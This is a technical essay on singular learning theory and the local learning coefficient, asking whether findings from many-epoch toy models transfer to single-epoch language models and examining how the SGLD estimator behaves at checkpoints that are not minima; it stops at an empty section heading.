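# Whether learning-coefficient findings from many-epoch toy models carry over to single-epoch language models

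## The learning coefficient and the Bayesian theory behind it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes learning in models, including neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Sumio Watanabe has developed it since the late 1990s. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how much room there is to change the parameters around a solution without making the predictions worse. In recent years researchers have estimated a local version of this coefficient in trained networks, hoping to detect changes inside them. They began with very small networks, and the applications now include language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*).

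A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The training loss is the average loss over the collected examples. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution those examples came from, which nobody can compute exactly but a held-out test set approximates. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. An epoch is one pass through the collected examples. Small experimental networks often train for many epochs, and large language models for about one.

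### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameter settings must always give different probability distributions. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change when the parameters move, must also be positive definite everywhere, so that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions. A straight line with an unknown slope and intercept is regular. A model that fails either condition is singular.

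Even a very simple model can be singular. In y = a·b·x, a line through the origin whose slope is a product, the settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same line. Neural networks have this kind of redundancy throughout. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going in and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

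Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that rescaling symmetries are generic and rather boring. The important point is that different solutions to the same problem can have different amounts of freedom around them, so it isn't enough to discount the redundant directions once and go back to the classical theory. The learning coefficient measures this freedom.

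### The volume law

Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss L, and a ball around it small enough that no parameter inside has a lower loss. Fix a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As the tolerance goes to zero this volume shrinks, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to say how:

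V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A smaller λ means the minimum is more degenerate. The volume then shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearly optimal parameters remain even at a strict tolerance.

Two losses with two parameters each show the difference. For L = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

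Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the loss L = w₁²·w₂⁴ is below ε whenever |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². If |w₂| is smaller than ε^(1/4), that bound exceeds 1, so the region includes the full width of the square. This gives a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). The parts above and below the strip, which narrow as |w₂| grows, bring the total area to 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while this region covers 0.76 of the square's total area of 4.

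When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the terms' coefficients add. A direction along which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, one along which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes nothing. When the terms multiply, as in the second example, the product has the smallest of their coefficients, because making either factor small is enough to make the loss small. A tie for the smallest coefficient produces the logarithm. If the true slope in the model y = a·b·x is zero, the loss is proportional to a²b², its low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, and the formula holds with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

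The loss of a regular model with d parameters looks like a quadratic bowl near its minimum, so λ = d/2. This is why people describe the LLC as half an effective number of parameters. Ji and colleagues illustrate the singular case with the loss (u + v)², where changes in u and v can cancel. The low-loss region is a strip, and λ = 1/2, as if the model had one parameter instead of two. The effective number of parameters need not be a whole number, but Lau and colleagues offer an interpretation based on information that does not rely on counting parameters. When m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when an already small tolerance is halved.

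*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cautions against picturing a low LLC as a broad, flat basin. The loss a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c·w₃² has λ = 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, so a very shallow bowl and a very steep one get the same value. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²·w₂⁴ have identical second derivatives at the origin, all zero, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. Because λ doesn't depend on the size of the curvature, a direction in which the loss rises by a billionth of w² still adds a full 1/2 in the limit, although it would look flat at any tolerance one could use in practice.

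In a singular model, the LLC, λ, varies with the solution and with the distribution the model is trained to match. In a regular model, λ is d/2 at every minimum, so it cannot be used to distinguish between solutions.

### Free energy and the price of complexity

The volume law describes the shape of a loss function near a minimum, and it holds regardless of how that minimum was reached. Bayesian inference connects the law to learning.

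A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It begins with a prior, a distribution over all settings, and after n examples holds a posterior, which weights each setting w by its prior density times exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the training loss. The total weight of a region of parameter space says how strongly the learner believes that a good solution lies there. Minus the logarithm of that weight, before dividing by the total over all regions, is the region's free energy F. Low free energy means high posterior weight. For a neighborhood of a minimum w₀, Watanabe's free energy formula reads

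F = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded

The first term measures misfit, as the total loss over all n examples at the best point of the region. The second penalizes complexity and comes from the volume law. With n examples, the exponential factor removes most of the weight of any parameter whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum, so what remains is roughly the volume V(1/n). This volume is about n^(−λ) times a power of log n, and its negative logarithm gives the second and third terms. The prior affects only the bounded remainder, provided it is positive near w₀.

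For regular models, the complexity penalty is (d/2)·log n, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models. Under that criterion, a network with millions of parameters would almost never fit well enough to offset its penalty. Murfet and colleagues point out that applying the criterion to networks is a mathematical error, because its derivation requires a quadratic minimum, which networks do not have. The penalty can be modest when λ is far below d/2.

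The two main terms grow at different speeds, so the trade-off between fit and simplicity depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simpler region of parameter space has an LLC lower by 10 than a more accurate region, but a loss higher by 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units to the simpler region's relative free energy and the lower LLC subtracts 69, so the simpler region has overwhelmingly more posterior weight. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower LLC subtracts only 115, so the more accurate region has nearly all the weight. At some critical sample size in between, most of the posterior weight moves from one region to the other. If two regions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the region with the lower LLC keeps gaining posterior weight relative to the other as n grows.

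Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes Bayesian learning in singular models as a series of such jumps between neighborhoods, whereas regular models narrow steadily around one answer. The formula alone does not guarantee these jumps. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that the expansion leaves the lower-order terms unspecified, and that in a real system those terms could hide or prevent a jump that the leading terms suggest.

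The same coefficient affects how well the learner predicts new data. Adding an example to the first n raises the free energy, on average, by exactly the Bayesian learner's expected loss on that example. By the formula, this increase is the loss of the best parameter plus λ·(log(n+1) − log n). The difference of logarithms is close to 1/n, so the expected excess loss over the best parameter is about λ/n. With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the excess is about 0.001 per example.

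This result concerns predictions averaged over the entire posterior, whereas a trained network is a single point. For point estimates, such as the parameter with the highest posterior density, Murfet and colleagues state that the error also falls in proportion to 1/n, but with a constant that is generally larger than λ. In regular models the two constants are equal. So even if we ignore gradient descent, λ/n does not give the test error of one network, and a lower LLC is at best indirect evidence of better generalization.

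### Assumptions, and the gap to gradient descent

The theorems rest on several conditions, and language models strain most of them.

The n examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Tokens within a text are not independent, so the natural unit is a whole stretch of text. Even then, the usual training loss sums over overlapping prefixes of the same passage, so it is not strictly the log likelihood of independent observations. Hoogland and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small transformer trained on regression problems, and both versions of the loss gave the same ordering of LLC estimates.

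The point w₀ must be a local minimum of the population loss, and the free energy formula also requires it to be at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss. Researchers apply sampling estimators of the LLC to checkpoints saved partway through training, even though these are typically not local minima.

The theory requires a large number of examples but doesn't specify how many. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory inherently asymptotic and aims to develop a version for finite samples. Watanabe himself remarks that for a deep network even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity.

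The theory also requires two technical conditions. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, which is not straightforwardly true for ReLU networks. The log-likelihood ratio between the best model and any other must also have a variance bounded by a multiple of its mean. This second condition holds automatically when the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

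The theory's largest assumption is that learning follows the Bayesian posterior. The complexity penalty, the jumps as n grows and the λ/n law are all theorems about a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. SGD follows a single path from a random start and can fail to reach a region that the posterior would favor. It is also unclear whether n should be the number of distinct examples or the number of steps taken. In a footnote, Lau and colleagues write that the LLC's role in a network's biases is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD.

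Some results partly connect SGD to the Bayesian posterior. SGD's long-run distribution would approximate a Bayesian posterior if its noise were the same in all directions and the loss had no degenerate minima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes, and SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a degenerate direction. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) allows for degeneracy by modeling late training as diffusion through a porous medium. The resulting local steady state resembles the posterior, reweighted by how accessible each region is, but the result requires long run times, large batches and parameters close to a critical point.

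Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a candidate for how an idealized SGD, with equal noise in all directions and a very small learning rate, drifts from a point of zero loss on a fixed dataset. In this candidate, SGD drifts toward points with a lower LLC, and the pull grows without bound near them. This is the most direct theoretical support for applying the Bayesian picture to gradient descent. However, Larsson does not prove that the idealized SGD converges to this candidate, and leaves open how the result connects to Watanabe's. Larsson's result concerns the training loss on a fixed sample, while Watanabe's concerns the population loss as the sample grows.

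Because the theory is incomplete, the case for using the LLC on trained networks rests on experiments. Most of these trained small models on a limited dataset for many epochs, until they were close to a minimum. A language model sees most of its data only once, and its training stops while the loss is still falling. The question is which small-model findings hold without repeated data or convergence.

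## Repeated data, convergence and equilibrium

Many-epoch toy models and single-epoch language models differ in four ways: how often training reuses its data, how close the parameters come to a minimum, whether training has reached equilibrium, and whether the network can represent the true distribution. A finding may depend on one of these and not on the others. For example, a finding that depends only on convergence to a minimum could hold in a toy model trained without repeated examples, yet be absent from a language model trained on all its data four times.

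### Defining the four differences

Reuse is the number of examples processed during training divided by the number of distinct examples. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the standard formula for predicting a language model's loss does not distinguish between these two counts. Reuse can also vary between sources within a single run, so *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) counts repetitions separately for a scarce source. If a tenth of a 1-trillion-token run comes from a source with 20 billion distinct tokens, that source is repeated five times, even if most other text is used once or not at all.

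A model has converged when its parameters are near a local minimum of a loss. It matters which loss, because the training loss and the population loss usually have their minima at different points. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that the parameters are near either minimum, since training also slows near saddle points and may speed up again later. Chang, Tu and Bergen use the word more loosely in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, where they call their models largely converged late in training. They were tracking the models' predictions, which can settle while the parameters are still some way from a minimum.

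Training has reached equilibrium when the chance of finding the parameters in a given region no longer depends on where training began. This is a property of many runs, so it can't be established from a single run. A run can converge even when training hasn't reached equilibrium. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that noiseless training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and it filters out the stuck runs before comparing training with its Bayesian theory. Those runs had converged, but their final parameters still depended on their starting point.

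A sampler can also reach equilibrium without converging, because adding constant noise keeps it moving. The LLC estimator relies on this. It calculates the coefficient from how far the sampler's average loss stays above the loss at its starting point. This requires equilibrium only near one solution, which is much easier to reach than equilibrium across the whole parameter space.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that, under idealized conditions, SGD's equilibrium is a Bayesian posterior whose temperature is proportional to the learning rate. Language-model developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the equilibrium keeps changing.

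The last difference is realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. The size of the loss does not settle this, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have a positive loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law, as a sum of three terms:

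L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of the text, the second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from having only D training tokens. Only the second term concerns realizability. It is positive for every finite N, so if the law is right, no language model can represent its data exactly.

### Cases that separate them

In modular addition, a popular toy task, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a small transformer trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, with the whole training set in every step. That is about 153 million uses of some 3,830 examples. If each example had instead been drawn at random from all the pairs,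 each pair would still have come up about 12,000 times, but the training loss and the population loss would have been the same. The repetition matters here because it was confined to part of the population.

The toy model of superposition, in contrast, has an unlimited supply of inputs. In the version that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, each input has six coordinates, one of which takes a random value between 0 and 1 while the rest are zero. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 points and trained on them for 4,500 epochs in batches of 20, which makes 225,000 steps and 4.5 million uses of a data point. They could easily have generated 4.5 million new points instead. That single-pass run could still converge if the learning rate decreased suitably, but it would converge to a minimum of the population loss.

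These two tasks also differ in realizability. Networks learn modular addition perfectly, although their loss would reach zero only with infinitely large weights. The superposition model must represent six features in two hidden dimensions. Its loss is still 0.048 when it arranges them as a regular hexagon, the best solution that Chen and colleagues tabulate.

A language model can repeat its data without converging. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 20 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which training for up to four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. If the fourth pass still lowers the loss almost as fast as new text would, the model is not yet at a minimum.

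Text can repeat even in a single pass. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 0.89 epochs of each source, so no document appeared twice. But they left deduplication to the publishers of the original datasets, so a passage shared by two documents could still appear twice.

### Why fresh data removes the training-set minimum

The gradient of the population loss is the average of the per-example gradients over the data distribution. If the next batch consists of new examples, drawn independently of everything that shaped the current parameters, its gradient equals the population gradient on average. This holds for any batch size, though larger batches give less noisy gradients.

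On a second pass this is no longer true, because the parameters have already moved to lower the loss on these particular examples, which therefore no longer fairly represent how the model does on new ones. Batches from a fixed set instead give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the training loss. For example, a one-parameter model trained repeatedly on ten fixed numbers to predict their mean, with steps that keep shrinking, will end at the mean of those ten, whereas the same procedure with new numbers every time approaches the true mean. Training on a shuffled dataset is equivalent to training on fresh data until the second epoch begins.

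Some toy-model findings depend on a fixed training set that the network can fit in more than one way. The main example is grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set. Single-pass training has no fixed set to fit, so memorizing an example helps only if that example, or something very like it, comes back. Duplicated passages do come back, so memorizing them can help. A change in the mixture of sources partway through training also changes the population loss.

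A single-pass run may even do badly on the examples it has seen. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, construct a linear regression problem with one informative direction and many uninformative ones. In one instance, a predictor that fits every training label exactly needs 500 examples to bring its test error down to about 0.25, while the best predictor built from the training examples needs about 15. For a range of dataset sizes, every predictor that is built from the training examples and generalizes well has a higher training error than one that always outputs zero. One-pass SGD with a large learning rate finds such predictors. Over most of that range, reusing the same examples at the same learning rate would be unstable, because each step overshoots the label by more than the previous error. The setup, which Ranade and Sahai call a deliberate caricature, shows that good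 single-pass training need not end near a training-set minimum, but it doesn't show that language models behave this way.

Repetition can also change what a network learns, for better or worse. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) describes targets that depend on a hidden direction in the input. For some of these targets, when the number of samples is proportional to the input dimension, multi-pass SGD can detect this direction but one-pass SGD cannot. However, *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that one additional pass can greatly worsen the population loss, even in convex problems. These results concern simple or worst-case problems, but they are reason enough not to assume that repetition is harmless.

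### How often language models repeat their data

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) calls single-epoch training typical of large language models, while Lovelace and colleagues say repetition across epochs is already widespread. Both can be right, because developers often repeat their best sources and use the rest once or less. The developers of *The Common Pile*, an openly licensed text collection from 2025, aimed to repeat any source at most six times over a run of 1 trillion tokens. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 27 trillion distinct tokens, but the developers still found excessive repetition in high-value subsets when training the first model. Fine-tuning also often takes several epochs. The developers of Olmo 3 used two, according to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*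 (2026).

Developers will probably repeat training data more in the future. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. To study how developers should train when text runs out, they used only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, too many epochs made the loss on held-out text rise. They then tuned the number of epochs together with the learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The best settings used 16 epochs for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion, with weight decay 8 to 32 times the usual value.

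Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The damage from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. In the simplest version of their formula, the damage is proportional to the number of epochs after the first times the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. This product is 22.5 for a 300-million-parameter model trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, and 0.15 for a model trained for four epochs on 20 distinct tokens per parameter.

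So a few epochs of ordinary pretraining should differ little from a single pass, at least in their effect on the loss. Sixteen epochs over a small corpus differ more, because the model overfits and the training loss and population loss begin to diverge. Even sixteen epochs is far fewer than the thousands common in toy models.

### Four meanings of n

The theory's central variable, n, also needs care, because researchers use the letter for four different quantities.

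In the free energy formula, n is the number of independent examples the posterior is conditioned on. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of the superposition model at various n and found that most of its weight moved from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700. Each n defines a separate posterior, so this shift did not occur during training.

The second meaning is the size of the training set, which was 1,000 in their SGD runs. For text, the size depends on what counts as an example. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) count whole contexts, the stretches of text that a model reads at once. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, counting tokens instead would make n 2,000 times larger but add only 7.6 to log n.

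The n in the posterior is also different from the number of training steps, though people speak as if they were the same. The difference is clear in many-epoch training, where Chen and colleagues took 225,000 steps on a fixed training set of 1,000 points. In single-pass training, the number of distinct examples seen does grow with every step. But the posterior at n evaluates every parameter setting on all n examples together, while SGD has used each example once, at parameters that have since changed. Chen and colleagues state that jumps of the posterior and jumps during SGD need not be related, and they never observed SGD going from a pentagon to a hexagon.

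Finally, n is a setting in the LLC estimator:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint)

The theory suggests an inverse temperature β of 1/log n, so a million examples would give nβ ≈ 72,000. Chen and Murfet explain that researchers often choose other values because the sampler behaves better with them. The sampler and the formula use n and β only through their product, so this n need not match the size of any dataset. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) lists nβ among the estimator's settings. A larger nβ keeps the sampler at lower losses, so it probes the landscape at a finer scale. Changing nβ can change the estimate even when the network and its training data stay the same.

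### Measuring how SGD spreads

Even if SGD does not follow the posterior, the LLC might still govern how it moves. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this in *Almost Bayesian* (2025), which models late training as diffusion through a porous medium. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In their theory, it grows as time to the power d/(2λ), where λ is the LLC and d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD fills the region it can reach. They predict that d is never larger than λ.

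They measured weight movement and LLC estimates in three kinds of networks. The first were small image classifiers trained for 100 or 250 epochs on 5,000 handwritten digits. The second were larger image models, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and fine-tuned on smaller versions of the images from 200 of its classes. The third were language models with 1 million, 15 million and 33 million parameters that write simple stories. The predicted power law fitted the language models' movement well (r² = 0.98), and d was below λ in all three. For the smallest, the LLC estimate was 32 and d was 21.4.

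This support is weaker than it seems because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the observed exponent and the LLC estimate, so d ≤ λ holds exactly when the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the LLC is. The check confirms that the weights spread more slowly than in Brownian motion, but not that the LLC determines how fast they spread. The digit classifiers provide better evidence, since their LLC estimates correlated strongly with the total distance moved under SGD. The correlation was not strong under Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and whose variant AdamW is standard for language models.

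They also trained 500 small networks on the same 512 points for 200 epochs, discarded those that had not converged, and compared the solutions with samples from an approximate posterior. SGD favored a different group of solutions than the posterior did. After they corrected for how accessible each group was, the two distributions agreed closely. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the observed SGD solutions, so some of the agreement is due to fitting.

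None of these experiments covers single-pass training far from a minimum. The story-writing models had already been trained to convergence, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained them for only 1,000 more steps, on the original dataset and with a small learning rate. Their theory also assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state.

### The premises of a transfer argument

To argue from a toy model to a language model, one needs five premises:

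1. The finding holds in the toy model.
2. Repeated data did not cause it.
3. Convergence did not cause it.
4. It does not need equilibrium.
5. An LLC estimate means the same thing in a language model as in the toy model.

The first premise does not always hold. Chen and colleagues obtained negative LLC estimates at the most degenerate solutions of the superposition model. A true coefficient cannot be negative, though the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. The second and third premises need separate tests, because a toy model trained on fresh data can converge and a language model trained on repeated data may not.

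How strong the fourth premise must be depends on the finding. The claim that training prefers solutions with a low LLC relies on the posterior for its explanation, so it requires equilibrium or some substitute. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only conjecturally related to the stages of SGD training in transformers. The claim that LLC estimates change when a network acquires new internal structure requires much less. Researchers can treat the neighborhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does, and sample from it without assuming that training as a whole has reached equilibrium.

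The fifth premise involves realizability, which means that the model can represent the data distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues prove a theorem connecting the learning coefficient to data compression, but only for independent examples from such a distribution. They also point out that nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so estimates can't be checked against it.

If any of the five premises fails, the toy model does not support the claim about language models. The claim may still be true, but the evidence would have to come from language models themselves. Even if all five hold, other differences, such as size, architecture and optimizer, could prevent a finding from carrying over.

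## What the estimator measures in a network that has not converged

An LLC estimate may not mean the same thing in a language model as in a toy model, because language-model training stops before reaching a minimum. The sampling procedure still produces an estimate, since its formula doesn't require a minimum. That estimate depends on the remaining slope of the loss at the checkpoint and the sampler's settings, as well as on degeneracy.

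### How the sampler works

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced measures how far the loss rises, on average, when the parameters wander around a checkpoint w*. They wander according to the localized posterior, whose density at w is proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favors low loss, and the inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly it does so. The second term is a Gaussian penalty on the distance from the checkpoint, with localization strength γ. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC, because confining a sampler to a ball with a hard edge is difficult.

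Exact sampling is out of reach for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in which each step costs roughly as much as a step of ordinary training. A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats three operations:

1. Draw a small batch of examples, record its loss and compute the gradient ∇L.
2. Move the parameters by (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L + γ·(w* − w)], where ε is the step size. The gradient term pulls downhill and the other term pulls back toward the checkpoint.
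3. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every parameter.

The recorded loss climbs at first and should then level off. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding the losses from the climb and warn that even a slow upward drift afterward can mean the LLC is seriously underestimated. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average of the remaining losses and the loss at the checkpoint.

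If the checkpoint is a minimum and the Gaussian penalty is negligible, the estimator gives the learning coefficient. Along a direction in which the loss rises quadratically, the sampled loss averages 1/(2nβ) above the minimum, however steep the curve. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which is that direction's contribution in the volume law. The contributions from more degenerate directions also match the volume law.

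Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average amount by which the sampled parameters' loss exceeds the checkpoint's, which matters for language models.

### Networks whose coefficient is known

Testing the estimator requires a network whose true learning coefficient is known, and such networks are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but it works only for polynomials in two variables. The one realistic test case is the deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only linear maps, but many sets of matrices multiply to the same map, so its minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024.

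Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 random networks of this kind, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and used each network's weights to generate its data. The estimates followed Aoyagi's formula closely at all sizes. In a second experiment, they trained the networks with SGD for 50,000 steps and started the sampler from the trained weights. The estimates remained accurate even though SGD does not land exactly on a minimum.

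Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in this comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optima, and a randomly chosen optimum may have a higher one. So they built a benchmark in which they know the exact coefficient at each starting point. It includes maximally degenerate optima in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. It includes more typical optima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating their exact coefficients is infeasible in larger ones.

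Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter, a technique called preconditioning, were accurate over a wider range of settings and better at ranking networks by learning coefficient. They prefer the one based on the RMSProp optimizer because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a preconditioned sampler of this kind.

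The errors also varied with degeneracy. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate optima and accurate at typical ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical optima. So if a network becomes more degenerate during training, part of the change in its estimate may come from a change in the sampler's error.

No theorem explains why SGLD works as well as it does for local sampling, and Hitchcock and Hoogland describe this as an open problem. In a deep linear network with two or more layers, the gradient grows faster than linearly far from the minimum, and under that condition full-batch SGLD diverges.

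The calibration also covers only a narrow set of conditions. Every network could represent its data exactly, and every starting point was either optimal or the end of a long training run. The larger networks had a million examples, so nβ was about 72,000, and γ was 1. Language-model experiments use very different settings. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper, sets nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100 or 300.

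### One direction with a slope

A single parameter is enough to show what changes away from a minimum. Suppose that near the checkpoint the loss has slope g and curvature h, so that moving the parameter by x changes the loss by g·x + h·x²/2. The localized posterior is then a Gaussian. Writing A = γ + nβh, its variance is 1/A and its center is at −nβg/A, somewhat downhill from the checkpoint. The average change in loss, multiplied by nβ, is

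estimate = nβh/(2A) − (nβg)²·(2γ + nβh)/(2A²)

The first term comes from curvature and is never negative at a minimum. The second comes from the slope and always lowers the estimate. The true coefficient of this loss at its minimum is 1/2. With h = 10, the formula gives:

| nβ | γ | Slope g | Curvature term | Slope term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
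| 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −37.5 | −37.0 |

In the first row the checkpoint is an exact minimum, but the estimate is only half the true value because the Gaussian penalty constrains the parameter as strongly as the data do. A direction contributes close to its full 1/2 only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ. This threshold was about 0.00001 in the largest deep linear networks, and it is 4.6 with the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for a two-layer language model. Curvatures in the two kinds of network aren't on the same scale, but the thresholds differ so much that accuracy in one setting is little evidence of accuracy in the other.

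The second row adds a modest slope. The minimum is now only 0.05 away and its loss is only 0.0125 lower, but this is enough to make the estimate negative. A negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the estimator to networks trained to satisfy differential equations, explains that a negative value means the chain spent much of its time at lower losses than the starting point, so the starting point was not a minimum. In a real network, though, the estimate adds up contributions from millions of directions, and a positive total can hide many negative ones. The total can also rise during training because the slope is shrinking, with no change in curvature or degeneracy.

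Changing the settings does not remove the problem. A higher nβ brings the curvature term close to 1/2 but also increases the error from the slope, because it pulls the sampler more strongly toward the minimum. A very large γ shrinks both terms toward zero. A small γ helps in this example because the minimum is nearby, but on a slope with no curvature the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ, which is −0.75 when γ = 300 and −75 when γ = 3. Localization is therefore most useful when the network is still far from a minimum, as it is early in training.

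Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studies an alternative estimator that multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² and does not use the checkpoint's loss. At a minimum of the loss, under the theory's conditions, this also converges to the learning coefficient. But on a slope with no curvature, it has the same magnitude as the usual estimator and the opposite sign, +0.75 instead of −0.75 in the case above. Cai concludes that away from a minimum both numbers describe how the loss responds at a particular scale, and uses the name LLC only at minima.

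The choice of measurement can reverse an apparent trend. In Cai's measurements of five small digit classifiers, the raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run. But part of that variance, an estimated 77.5% at epoch 40, came from evaluating the loss on different small batches. After Cai subtracted this noise, all five runs showed a dip in the middle of training followed by a rise.

### The case for estimates away from minima

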